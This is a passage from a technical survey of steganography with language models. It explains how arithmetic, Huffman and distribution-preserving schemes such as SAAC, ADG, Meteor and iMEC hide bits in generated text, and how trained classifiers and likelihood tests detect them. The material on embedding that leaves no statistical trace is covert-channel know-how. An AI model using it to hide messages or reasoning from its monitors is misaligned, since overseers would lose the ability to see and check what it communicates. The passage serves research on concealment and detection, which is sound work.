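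The generator's probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals. In the pond example, "clear" gets 0 to 0.5, "blue" 0.5 to 0.75, "green" 0.75 to 0.9 and "still" 0.9 to 1. A payload that starts 1100 is a binary fraction between 0.75 and 0.8125, so the sender writes "green". The program then divides the "green" interval in proportion to the next token's probabilities. If those were again 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the most likely token would cover 0.75 to 0.825, and the sender would write it. The receiver would then know the payload's first three bits, because every binary fraction in that interval starts with 110. The interval's width of 0.075 corresponds to 3.74 bits, and the remaining 0.74 bits carry over to later tokens, which settle the fourth bit.

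A random payload is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so it lands in the interval for "green" exactly 15% of the time. Over a long text, the payload rate approaches the entropy of 1.743 bits per token, and the stego text follows the generator's distribution. With GPT-2's probabilities unmodified, Ziegler and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.00000006 bits. Computers store the intervals with limited precision, which can leave traces that later work examined. Arithmetic coding was invented for data compression, and the sender in effect runs a decompressor on random bits. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (2025) describes this as a key idea of steganography with large language models.

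| | Ordinary sampling | Two-bit blocks | Huffman code | Arithmetic coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| blue | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| green | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| still | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Payload (bits per token) | none | 2 | 1.75 | 1.743 |
| Log-loss (bits per token) | 1.743 | 2.265 | 1.757 | 1.743 |
| KL divergence (bits per token) | 0 | 0.265 | 0.007 | 0 |
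| Average evidence over 100 tokens (bits) | 0 | 26.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

### How the evidence adds up

The last row of the table assumes 100 positions with the same four probabilities. For fixed blocks, 26.5 bits of evidence corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 90 million to one. A likelihood-ratio test with a 1% false positive rate would catch almost all such texts. A perplexity threshold would do just as well, as it did for the equal-length code.

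For the Huffman code, 0.7 bits corresponds to a ratio of about 1.7 to one. At the same false positive rate, the likelihood-ratio test would detect about 10% of 100-token texts and 80% of 1,000-token texts, while a perplexity threshold would detect only about 2% and 4%. The perplexity threshold does worse because the only evidence is the relative frequency of "green" and "still", but log-loss also varies with how often "clear" occurs by chance, and this variation hides the evidence.

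Huffman coding does this well only because the example's probabilities are close to powers of one half. Dai and Cai pointed out in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) that both earlier schemes depended on unstated assumptions of this kind about fluent text. Their examples were the openings "I like your" and "It is on top". The first can continue with "work", "style", "game" and many other words, and the smallest GPT-2 model gave its next token an entropy of 11.2 bits. The second nearly always continues with "of", and the entropy was 0.43 bits. A Huffman code can't make a codeword shorter than one bit, so the payload would lead the sender to write "of" at most half the time. If the model gave "of" a probability of 95%, the sender would write something else at least ten times as often as the model would.

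For fixed blocks, Dai and Cai derived the divergence at each step, assuming that the sender samples a word from the chosen bin instead of taking the likeliest. It is

$$D(P_{\text{cover}}\|P_{\text{stego}}) = k - H(B)$$

where k is the number of bits per block and H(B) is the entropy of the bins' total probabilities. If the bins are equally likely, the divergence is zero. If one bin holds nearly all the probability, it is close to k. The pond example gives 2 − 1.743, or 0.257 bits, slightly less than the 0.265 in the table because the divergence runs in the other direction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, later used the same fact to design a scheme that regroups the vocabulary at every step into groups of nearly equal probability.

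To see how often the assumptions held, Dai and Cai had GPT-2 write 50 passages of 40 tokens and computed the divergence at all 2,000 steps. With eight bins, the divergence averaged 0.7 bits. Many steps were close to zero, but a second cluster lay near the maximum of 3. With Huffman coding, the divergence averaged 0.12 bits, with a second cluster near the maximum of 1. That average is about 16 times the figure in the pond example, and much of it comes from steps like "It is on top", where the next word is almost certain.

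They related these figures to detection through the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate that any detector could achieve. Pinsker's inequality limits it to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\sum_t D_t}$$

where D_t is the divergence at step t in bits. At the average rates Dai and Cai measured, this limit passes 1, and so guarantees nothing, after five tokens for fixed blocks and 25 for Huffman coding. A useless guarantee doesn't prove that a detector will succeed, but neither scheme could promise safety beyond a sentence or so.

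### Waiting for a safe position

Dai and Cai's own scheme, patient-Huffman, hides bits only where the Huffman code's distribution is close to the model's. At each step it builds the code and measures the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is below a set threshold, the payload determines the token. Otherwise the program samples a token in the ordinary way and moves to the next position. The receiver can repeat the measurement to identify which tokens carry payload. With a suitable threshold, a sender would use the pond position and skip "It is on top".

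Patient-Huffman coding leaves less evidence of a hidden message than ordinary Huffman coding, but it carries fewer bits per word. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) compared the two on news text. Patient-Huffman carried 1.83 bits per word with a divergence of 0.27 bits, while ordinary Huffman coding with eight candidate words carried 2.39 bits per word with a divergence of 1.02 bits.

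But a fixed threshold limits only the evidence from each token, and the total still grows with the length of the text. To guarantee a small total for text of any length, the threshold would have to keep shrinking. The sender would then have to keep finding positions where the model's probabilities are almost exactly powers of one half. Dai and Cai saw many steps with a divergence close to zero, but acknowledged that it would be hard to show in theory that fluent text always contains such steps.

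### Text that is too predictable

Fixed blocks flatten the distribution and raise perplexity. Most practical systems also discarded all but the K most likely tokens, which lowers perplexity. Shen and colleagues give three reasons for doing this with arithmetic coding: rare tokens can make the text read badly, dividing the interval among the whole vocabulary is slow, and the division soon reaches the limits of numerical precision.

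If the sender in the pond example drops "still" and rescales the rest, "clear" appears 55.6% of the time, "blue" 27.8% and "green" 16.7%. The log-loss falls from 1.743 to 1.567 bits. A detector that flags only high perplexity would find this text less suspicious than cover text. The divergence, however, is 0.152 bits per token, about 20 times that of the Huffman code. In general it is

$$D(P_{\text{stego}}\|P_{\text{cover}}) = -\log_2 Z_K$$

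where Z_K is the total probability of the tokens that remain, here 0.9. Over 100 positions this adds up to 15 bits. Ordinary sampling would go that long without a single "still" only about once in 38,000 texts.

Truncating the list of candidate words reversed the usual relation, so that a larger payload left less evidence. In Shen and colleagues' news experiment, increasing the candidates for Huffman coding from eight to 128 raised the payload from 2.39 to 4.20 bits but lowered the divergence from 1.02 to 0.43 bits per word. Zhang and colleagues found the same on movie reviews, where enlarging the pool from two words to 32 raised the payload from 1 bit to 3.7 and lowered the divergence from 1.96 to 0.66. A sender who used a smaller pool hid less, but stayed closer to the top of the list and left a stronger trace in each word. When Shen and colleagues tested fixed blocks, the divergence instead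 rose with the payload, from 1.92 bits per word at one bit to 2.68 at three.

A perplexity detector therefore has to look for text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising, and must split its allowed false-alarm rate between the two checks. It still misses schemes in which flattening the distribution offsets the effect of truncating it, as in the earlier three-word code. Truncation is also detectable only when it differs from the source's normal sampling. If a service always samples from its top 300 tokens, stego text restricted to the same tokens shows no sign of truncation.

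### Self-adjusting arithmetic coding

Ziegler and colleagues had used the same cutoff, usually 300 tokens, at every step. Shen and colleagues showed that no single cutoff works well. Even when they kept 900 tokens, one step in twenty had a divergence above 0.32 bits, while for most steps fewer than 50 tokens would have met their targets.

Self-adjusting arithmetic coding (SAAC) chooses how many of the most probable tokens to keep at each step. The sender sets a limit δ on the divergence, and SAAC keeps the smallest number of top tokens whose total probability is at least 2^(−δ). In one example, it kept 10 tokens after "Following the retreat" and wrote "of". After "Following the retreat of the", where many nouns could follow, it kept 1,059 and wrote "British".

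With a constant limit of 0.01 bits, truncation could still add 10 bits of evidence over 1,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues therefore suggested a limit that shrinks as δ₀/t² at step t. The sum of all these limits is finite, so Pinsker's inequality gives a bound that holds for any length:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2\ln 2}{12}\,\delta_0}$$

For δ₀ = 0.01, this is about 0.076, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary GPT-2 texts could catch at most 8.6% of the stego texts. The guarantee covers only the effect of truncation, and only when the cover text is ordinary output from the same model.

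In tests on four datasets, SAAC carried 4.8 to 4.9 bits per word with the strictest constant limit of 0.01 bits. The measured divergence was 0.09 to 0.12 bits, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for a fixed cutoff of 900. Shen and colleagues report that, on average across the datasets, SAAC carried 15.3% more payload with 38.9% less divergence than the previous best method.

The measured divergence, however, was about ten times its supposed limit, so the truncation described by the formula can't be the whole cause. Rounding is a likely source of the rest, since the program stored its intervals with only 26 bits of precision. At a divergence of 0.1 bits per word, a detector using the same GPT-2 model would still gather about 10 bits of evidence from 100 words.

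Shen and colleagues also showed crowd workers the first three sentences of news articles and asked whether a given sentence was likely to come next. The workers accepted 51% of the SAAC sentences and 67% of the real ones. They rejected SAAC sentences mostly for factual errors, which a language model of that period would have made even without hiding a message.

### Fluency against statistical concealment

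The human tests showed a conflict between a sender's two aims, fooling readers and matching the language model's distribution. In a similar test by Ziegler and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the sentences written with Huffman or arithmetic coding at up to 3 bits per word. At 1 bit per word, the acceptance rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of human sentences. But arithmetic coding reached this level only at a temperature of 0.4, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. Divergence from GPT-2 was lowest at a temperature of 1, with about 4 bits per word, but readers were harder to fool at that setting.

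In the pond example, a temperature of 0.4 raises "clear" from 50% to 80% and cuts "still" from 10% to 1.4%. The log-loss falls to 1.24 bits and the payload to 0.93, while the divergence is 0.32 bits per token, more than for fixed blocks. Every word fits when a person reads a single sentence, but a detector that adds up evidence over many sentences can detect that the less obvious words appear too rarely.

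Yang and colleagues (2021) named this the perceptual-statistical imperceptibility conflict, or Psic effect, in their paper on VAE-Stega. VAE-Stega used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn sentences into a compact code and back, to bring the overall distribution of its output closer to that of human text. *Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected results for VAE-Stega and earlier schemes. The table shows their results for movie reviews, with payload rising from left to right in each cell. The divergence compares collections of stego and human sentences, so its scale differs from the bits per token used above.

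| Scheme | Payload (bits per word) | Perplexity | Divergence from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 30.7, 40.0, 74.5 | 11.8, 18.6, 29.7 |
| RNN-Stega, Huffman | 1.0, 1.8, 2.6 | 20.9, 24.8, 29.2 | 19.5, 18.6, 17.6 |
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 0.4, 1.4, 2.2 | 18.1, 21.6, 26.5 | 18.0, 16.2, 15.6 |
| VAE-Stega, Huffman | 1.0, 1.9, 2.6 | 45.1, 49.5, 59.5 | 10.8, 10.9, 10.9 |

RNN-Stega's text with the lowest perplexity diverged most from human writing. VAE-Stega had about twice the perplexity but only slightly more than half the divergence. Xiang and colleagues write that divergence grows with payload, but of these four schemes, only the one using fixed blocks clearly shows this. On tweets, RNN-Stega's divergence only fell from 8.3 to 8.2 as its perplexity rose from 23 to 32.

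The pattern makes sense if human reviews are less predictable than the words a model ranks as most likely. At one bit per word, RNN-Stega chooses between the top two candidates, which makes its text more predictable than a person's, so a larger pool brings it closer to human text. Fixed blocks force in unlikely words, so a larger payload moves the text further from human text. On this reading, the conflict appears only when the stego text starts out more predictable than the cover text.

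Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) re-examined the effect with newer models in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between cover text and stego text by training a GPT-2 model on each. On movie reviews, as RNN-Stega's payload increased from 2.0 to 3.4 bits per word, its perplexity rose from 10.2 to 17.0 and its divergence fell from 0.303 to 0.227. Ziegler's arithmetic coding showed the same trend, with divergence falling from 0.236 to 0.204.

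Lin and colleagues' own system gave Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, a few samples of cover text, asked it for a similar sentence, and used Huffman coding to choose the words. As payload increased, its perplexity rose from 8.8 to 45.0, while its divergence rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.186. Lin and colleagues concluded that the system did not suffer from the Psic effect. They also warned that perplexity and Jensen–Shannon divergence can't rank different systems because the underlying models differ too much, so comparisons within a system are more informative than comparisons between systems.

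Text can have low perplexity and still be badly written. One sample sentence in the VAE-Stega paper contains "the music and the music, the music, music of all the actors". Repetition is easy to predict, so a language model can score such text as fluent. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of sentences, it chose their system's sentence over VAE-Stega's about seven times as often as the reverse. Bihani and Rayz had already complained that studies used many different measures of how natural stego text seems to people, which makes claims about the conflict hard to compare.

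Lin and colleagues also trained three neural classifiers to tell stego text from cover text at about 2.5 bits per word. The classifiers were 94–97% accurate against RNN-Stega, 85–92% against Ziegler's arithmetic coding and 80–90% against Lin and colleagues' own system. Lin and colleagues left out SAAC, whose payload was much higher, and noted that some high-payload schemes can reduce accuracy to almost 50%, the level of guessing, even when the text is of extremely low quality. VAE-Stega, which was designed to balance fluency against concealment, was as easy to detect as RNN-Stega, with 95–96% accuracy.

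## Classifiers trained on examples, 2019–2023

Trained classifiers, like the three that Lin and colleagues used in 2024, had by then become the standard way to detect stego text. Researchers train them on labelled examples of cover and stego text to pick up whatever features separate the two. Researchers don't need the sender's language model, and they don't have to decide in advance whether to look for odd synonyms or unusual perplexity.

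### How researchers train a detector

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, followed the usual procedure. They trained one language model on about 1.3 million sentences from movie reviews, averaging about 20 words each, and another on about 2.6 million tweets, averaging about 10. For each embedding method and rate, they generated 10,000 stego texts and drew 10,000 cover texts at random from the original collection. They used 63% of the texts to train the classifier, 7% to check its progress and 30% to test it.

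The classifier turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, then combines the vectors and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to move the output toward 1 for stego texts and toward 0 for cover texts. The usual measure of error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If half the training texts are stego texts, this error is smallest when the output equals

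$$\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{P_{\text{stego}}(\text{text})}{P_{\text{cover}}(\text{text})}$$

Here r is the likelihood ratio from Neyman and Pearson's test. An output of 0.5, the usual threshold, corresponds to a ratio of 1. A perfect classifier would therefore rank texts in the same order as the best possible test, even though nobody has written down either distribution. A real classifier estimates the ratio from a few thousand examples, and the estimate holds only for texts like those examples.

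### What each network can pick up

The simplest widely used detector is FCN, a fully connected network that Yang, Huang and Zhang published in *A Fast and Efficient Text Steganalysis Method* (2019). It maps words to vectors, extracts correlations between them with a single hidden layer, and classifies the result. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the hidden layer as an average over the words, which would mean that FCN can use the mix of words in a text but not their order.

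Convolutional networks use word order over short distances. *TS-CSW* (Yang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) slides small windows along the text, each responding to a particular pattern of neighbouring words. The windows cover three, four or five words in news and reviews, and one, two or three in tweets and poems. The network has 128 windows of each size and keeps their strongest responses. A window could pick up a local error such as "they cost of wider interest", from Chang and Clark's sample passage. Wen and colleagues also built a convolutional detector, in *Convolutional Neural Network Based Text Steganalysis*, because hand-made features adapt poorly to new embedding methods.

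Recurrent networks keep a memory of earlier words, so they can connect words that are further apart. In *TS-RNN*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested a one-way network and a two-way version that also processes the text backwards. They reasoned that a payload changes the probability of each word given the words before it, and that the network could learn to recognise the change. The network could also estimate the embedding rate. On a mixture of texts with zero to five bits per word, the two-way version had F1 scores of 0.91 on news, 0.93 on movie reviews and 0.80 on tweets. F1 combines the share of each class that a detector finds with the share of its answers that are right.

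*A Hybrid R-BILSTM-C Neural Network Based Text Steganalysis* (2019) uses a two-way recurrent network to capture the long-range meaning of the text and convolution windows of several sizes to capture relations between nearby words.

Wu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Steganalysis With Graph Neural Networks*, represent a text as a graph instead of a sequence, with words as nodes and directed edges between associated words. Each node updates its vector with information from its neighbours, which helps with words that have several meanings. All texts share one matrix of how strongly words are associated, so what the network learns about a pair of words in one text applies to every other text.

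BERT is a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. A detector that uses BERT starts with vectors that already reflect each word's context, so it has less to learn from the labelled examples. Wang and colleagues describe such a detector by Zou and colleagues, which passes BERT's vectors through a two-way recurrent network and then gives more weight to the most informative words.

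These designs differ more in structure than in results. Wang and colleagues collected accuracies on movie reviews with messages hidden by RNN-Stega's Huffman code. At one bit per word, accuracy was 87.8% for FCN, 94.7% for TS-RNN, 95.2% for the graph network, 96.3% for R-BiLSTM-C and 97.0% for the BERT detector. At three bits per word, the figures were 80.2%, 91.7%, 92.3%, 92.3% and 92.9%. FCN trails the others by 7 to 13 points, so word order evidently matters. The others are within about two points of each other at each rate, and another hybrid without BERT reached 97.5% and 93.2%.

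Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors with BERT-style vectors are generally better. The best support in their tables comes from news text with Fang's fixed blocks at one bit per word, where the BERT detector reached 97.2% and no detector without such vectors exceeded 91.7%. But one detector that used BERT took 54 to 56 seconds on tests that TS-RNN finished in one to three.

### Detection rates and what moved them

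The table shows accuracies on movie-review sentences. Every test had equal numbers of cover and stego texts, so guessing would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 of each, trained on nine tenths of them and tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times so that every text was tested once.

| Embedding method | Detector and test | Text length | Low embedding rate | High embedding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
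| Fixed blocks | Two-way TS-RNN, Yang and colleagues | Single sentences | 91.0% at 1 bit per word | 99.6% at 5 bits |
| Fixed blocks | TS-RNN, Yi and colleagues | About 20 words | 95.4% at 1 bit | 91.5% at 3 bits |
| Huffman code | TS-RNN, Yi and colleagues | About 20 words | 94.7% at 1 bit | 91.7% at about 3 bits |
| Fixed blocks | TS-CSW, Zhang and colleagues | 5 to 200 words | 85.4% at 1 bit | 87.2% at 5 bits |
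| Huffman code | TS-CSW, Zhang and colleagues | 5 to 200 words | 89.1% at 1 bit | 64.5% at 3.7 bits |
| Arithmetic coding | TS-CSW, Zhang and colleagues | 5 to 200 words | 58.2% at 4.2 bits | 56.2% at 4.9 bits |

Huffman codes get harder to detect as the payload grows, which is consistent with their falling divergence. Results for fixed blocks are inconsistent across papers. Accuracy rises with the rate in the TS-RNN paper but falls in Yi and colleagues' tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it falls from 85.4% at one bit to 78.9% at three, then rises again.

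A likely reason is that the cover texts came from different sources. Yi's and Zhang's groups used sentences written by people. The TS-RNN paper used T-Steg, a collection of 396,000 texts in which the texts without a payload seem to be machine-generated too. A network that hides no bits has only one candidate at each step, so it always writes the most likely word. Hiding one bit per word changes such text the least and hiding five changes it the most, so detection gets easier as the payload grows. Compared with human writing, text with one bit per word is too predictable and text with five is too surprising, and at around three bits the two errors partly cancel.

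The size of the training set may matter as much as the embedding method. Yi's and Zhang's groups both tested FCN on tweets with a Huffman code at slightly over three bits per word, and it reached accuracies of 75.2% and 63.4% respectively. The groups used different language models, but Yi's group also trained on 6,300 texts of each kind and Zhang's on only 900. The convolutional detector beat FCN by 13 points with the larger training set but did no better than FCN with the smaller one, probably because a network needs many examples to learn patterns of word order. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the detector had too little training data rather than that the payload is well hidden.

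Unlike the ideal likelihood-ratio test, these classifiers can also do worse on longer texts. On T-Steg's Chinese poems with five characters per line and one bit per character, a version of TS-CSW scored 90.7% on four-line poems but 81.5% on eight-line ones. At two bits per character, it did better on the longer poems, as theory would predict.

Accuracy figures also don't show the high rate of false alarms. The precision and recall of the two-way TS-RNN at one bit per word imply that it wrongly flagged 3.6% of the movie reviews, 8.5% of the news and 18% of the tweets. These rates would make the classifier hard to use where hidden messages are rare.

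### Pre-training on cover text

The perplexity test that Meng and colleagues had used against NICETEXT did badly against text generated by neural networks. In the TS-CSW paper's comparison on news, it reached 53.2% at one bit per word, while TS-CSW reached 90.4%. At five bits, the perplexity test improved to 84.7%. The test flags surprising text, so it would do worse at low payloads if that text contained too many of the words the network rated most likely.

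Yi and colleagues thought that language models were the right tool for steganalysis. A language model writes the stego text, so its output should show statistical traces that a language model can measure. Others had treated steganalysis as ordinary text classification and looked for stronger networks.

To check this, Yi and colleagues trained a model on movie reviews and used it to write text with RNN-Stega's fixed-length code, which gives codes of equal length to a small pool of likely words. They used the same model to score 1,000 stego texts at each embedding rate and 1,000 cover texts. They plotted the perplexity at each word position, which is one divided by the word's probability, and the perplexity of whole texts. Stego and cover text differed clearly in both plots, and Yi and colleagues judged that a threshold on perplexity could separate most of them, though less well than the best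 detectors.

A detector normally lacks the sender's model, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two other networks of the same design, one with random weights and one trained on 10,000 cover texts. The random network gave cover and stego text similar perplexities, while the trained one gave them markedly different perplexities. Its training data contained no stego text and less than 1% as many sentences as the generator's. But the trained network and the generator had the same architecture and the same source of text, so the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated reference model would do as well.

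Yi and colleagues first trained a recurrent network on cover text alone, in one of two ways. LM-RNN learned to predict the next word. AE-RNN learned to compress a whole text into a single vector and rebuild the text from it, using the same weights for both steps. They then added a new output layer to classify text as cover or stego, and continued training the whole network on labelled examples.

Averaged over three embedding codes at three rates each, accuracy on movie reviews was 93.2% with random starting weights, 94.7% with LM-RNN and 94.9% with AE-RNN. On tweets, the averages were 89.6%, 90.2% and 90.6%. AE-RNN made about a quarter fewer errors than random starting weights on movie reviews and about a tenth fewer on tweets. It raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.2% on movie reviews with the fixed-length code at three bits, but brought no gain on tweets with the Huffman code at one bit.

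These gains needed no extra data, since the 6,300 cover texts used for pre-training were already in the labelled training set. Pre-training on 18,000 cover texts instead of 6,300 raised AE-RNN's averages to 95.3% on movie reviews and 91.7% on tweets. The classifiers also learned faster after pre-training. Pre-training needs to be done only once, because the same pre-trained network can be the starting point for every embedding method.

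Yi and colleagues recommend pre-training for the realistic case in which cover text is plentiful and stego text is scarce, but their experiments don't test that case. They varied the amount of unlabelled cover text but always used thousands of labelled stego texts, so it is unclear how much pre-training would help a detector trained on only fifty. Wen and colleagues addressed the shortage with a method that Wang and colleagues describe as meta-learning. It looks for what different kinds of stego text have in common, so that a new detection task needs fewer examples.

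### What the classifiers may have learned

In most of these tests, researchers train and test a classifier on the same embedding method, which a warden would rarely know. The first pond example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned to detect the equal-length code in texts with 40 such positions. It adds a point for each "green" or "still", subtracts one for each "clear", and flags positive totals, and it is right about 97% of the time. If the sender switches to the three-word code, the classifier fails just as a perplexity threshold did. It flags about 2% of both cover and stego texts, because nothing in its training examples made the absence of "still" suspicious.

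In Yi's and Zhang's tests, people wrote every cover text and a neural network wrote every stego text. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising machine writing. To rule this out, researchers would need a third group of texts, written by the same network with the same settings but without a hidden message.

Zhang and colleagues' own embedding scheme comes close to providing this group, because its text diverges from the model's ordinary distribution by only about 0.03 bits per word on movie reviews. FCN and TS-CSW were 54.8% and 54.4% accurate against the scheme on those reviews, and no better than guessing on tweets. With 900 training examples of each kind, the detectors could barely distinguish the model's ordinary text from human writing. Machine authorship alone therefore can't explain their 89% accuracy against the Huffman code at one bit per word, though it might explain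 more of a better-trained classifier's accuracy.

The restricted choice of words is a better explanation. At one bit per word, the Huffman code chose from a pool of two words and gave a divergence of 1.96 bits per word. If the model typically splits probability between those two words 70 to 30, picking evenly between them accounts for only 0.13 bits. The other 1.83 bits come from truncation, the exclusion of all other words, which can happen without a hidden message. In a 20-word sentence, the detector would have about 39 bits of evidence if the cover source used the model's whole vocabulary, but only 2.5 bits if it also kept to the top two words.

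Machine-written cover text can cause the same confusion. *TS-CNN* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of TS-CSW, used the same program to generate poems with and without hidden messages. For the cover poems, the program had only one candidate for each word after the first, so its 4,000 starting words could produce only 4,000 different poems. The detector was more than 97.5% accurate once the payload exceeded 10% of the text's size, but it may have learned to distinguish a program that always takes its first choice from one that doesn't. If so, it might also have flagged poems written by choosing among candidates at random, with no message hidden.

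Synonym substitution largely avoids the problem, because a person wrote both versions of the text and only the swapped words differ. Xiang, Guo and colleagues built a two-level convolutional network to detect such edits. Generated text contains accidental clues besides authorship. Yan and colleagues note that in current experiments the generator often stops abruptly once it has encoded the whole payload. A classifier could learn to spot these unfinished endings, but a sender could easily fix them.

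### When the source of the text changes

Researchers usually take training and test texts from the same collection, so the topics and style match. But a detector trained on movie reviews may wrongly flag ordinary news as containing hidden messages. Steganalysts who work on images call this problem cover-source mismatch.

A change of topic can make a classifier much less accurate even when it still ranks texts correctly. Suppose its scores for cover and stego text follow two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between them gives 95% accuracy. If a new topic raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 26% and accuracy falls to 87%. A shift of two standard deviations raises the false positive rate to 64% and cuts accuracy to 68%. The AUC stays at 0.99 because the classifier still ranks stego texts above cover texts as well as before,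 so a sample of ordinary text from the new source would be enough to reset the threshold. But if the patterns that revealed the payload in reviews don't occur in news, changing the threshold won't help.

*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) trained detectors on one dataset or embedding code and tested them on others. Its two fine-tuned large language models transferred better than the older neural detectors. The paper still describes the difference between datasets as "a significant challenge" for the fine-tuned models.

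One fix is to adapt the detector to the new source during training. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Xue and colleagues, who added an adaptation layer to the network and trained it with three loss functions. Adaptation methods typically use labelled texts from the old source and unlabelled texts from the new one. One part of the loss rewards correct labels and another penalises features whose distribution differs between the two sources, so the network has to rely on signs of a payload that look alike in both.

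This kind of learning matches the two distributions, which makes sense only if stego text is about equally common in both sources. If half the training texts carry a payload and almost none of the new ones do, a perfect match would make many ordinary texts look like stego text. Wang and colleagues' claim that this learning solves the problem of mismatched sources is therefore too strong.

### The same three datasets

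Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detectors in a 2026 survey and found that 46 used the Twitter dataset (2009), 43 used the IMDB movie reviews (2011) and 31 used the News collection (2017). The Twitter and IMDB datasets were originally used to classify opinions as positive or negative. Tests of detectors usually use sentences from these collections as cover text and give their opening words to the generator as prompts for stego text.

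Yan and colleagues found that researchers who share a benchmark still use different language models, prompts, detectors and measures, which makes their results harder to compare. They consider the three collections the only widely adopted benchmarks, and criticise the field for not keeping up with newer kinds of text and new ways of generating it. In *SN-Stego*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues also criticise existing datasets for "critical limitations" and offer a new one for social networks.

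The choice of detectors is just as dated. Inventors of new embedding methods most often test against FCN, TS-RNN, TS-CSW, R-BiLSTM-C and Wen and colleagues' convolutional network, all from 2019 or 2020. Bringing their accuracy down to 50% shows that a new method can evade detectors designed for the small recurrent generators of that period. A detector with access to the generator's own probabilities could still find the payload.

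## Embedding that preserves the model's distribution, and the tests that still catch it, 2021–2026

From 2021, designers of new embedding schemes tried to leave no evidence even for a detector that has the generator's own probabilities. They aim for distribution-preserving embedding, in which stego text follows the generator's ordinary output distribution exactly, or closely enough that no practical test can detect the difference. They usually offer a proof of this as well as tests against classifiers.

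### A definition based on efficient tests

The proofs use a definition that Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn published in 2002. It describes a game in which the warden chooses the messages to hide and the text that comes before them. The warden then receives either stego texts carrying those messages or ordinary samples from the same source, and must decide which it received. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) applies the game to language models. Its warden knows the model, the tokenizer and every detail of the scheme except the secret key that the sender and receiver share.

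A scheme is secure if, for every efficient test, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{stego}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{cover}]\right|$$

is negligible. This is the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than any such power grows.

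Unlike Cachin's perfect security, computational security doesn't have to hold against a warden with unlimited computing power. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the warden chooses a 1,000-bit message to be hidden. With unlimited time, the warden could decode the text with all 2¹²⁸ keys and check whether any of them produces the message. An ordinary text would almost never pass this test, so a match would show that the text contains the hidden message. No real computer could finish the search, so a scheme can be computationally secure even though this attack exists.

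### Encrypted bits in place of random numbers

A program that writes ordinary text uses a random number to choose each token. The sender can use encrypted payload bits instead, because they look random to anyone without the key. The bits are read as a binary fraction, as in arithmetic coding. In the pond example, where "clear" covers 0 to 0.5 and "green" covers 0.75 to 0.9, every word is still chosen as often as it would be in ordinary text.

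The security proof shows that any efficient test that could tell stego text from ordinary text could also be used to break the encryption. Someone with such a test could feed any string of bits into the sampler and run the test on the resulting text to learn whether the bits were encrypted or random. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can make that distinction.

The number also has to be fresh for every token. All binary fractions between 0.75 and 0.9 start with 11, so the receiver learns two bits from "green". If the sender deletes those two bits and uses the rest to choose the next token, the remaining number always lies between 0 and 0.6. If the next token had the same four probabilities, "clear" would then follow "green" 83% of the time, and "green" and "still" could never follow it. Arithmetic coding avoids this by stretching the remaining range to fill the whole line from 0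 to 1, though rounding limits its accuracy.

### How the schemes keep the distribution

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) compares its scheme with earlier ones, including adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. ADG divides the possible tokens into groups of nearly equal probability. The payload determines the group, and a random draw selects a token from it. In the pond example, "clear" can form one group and the other three words another. Each group has a probability of 0.5, so the token can carry one bit without changing any word's frequency. If the most even split available were 45 to 55, a random payload would still select each group half the time, slightly distorting the distribution.

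Meteor, which Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, solves the problem of reused bits. At every token, it scrambles the payload bits with a fresh mask generated from the key and uses the result as the random number that selects the token. The token then conveys the leading bits shared by every number in its interval. In the pond example, "clear" conveys one bit, "blue" and "green" convey two each, and "still" conveys three, for an average of 1.6 bits out of an entropy of 1.743. Meteor loses the rest because it starts over at the next token.

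Iterative minimum-entropy coupling (iMEC), a 2023 scheme by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, builds a joint distribution of messages and tokens. Each message must keep its own probability in this joint distribution, and so must each token. Suppose the message is two random bits. The sender can write "clear" for 00 or 01, "blue" for 10, and for 11 either "green" 60% of the time or "still" 40% of the time. All four words then have exactly their natural frequencies. The information that the token gives about the message is

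$$H(\text{message})+H(\text{token})-H(\text{message, token})$$

where H is entropy. The first two terms are fixed, so the joint distribution with the lowest entropy conveys the most, here 1.5 bits. If the receiver sees "clear", later tokens have to settle whether the message was 00 or 01.

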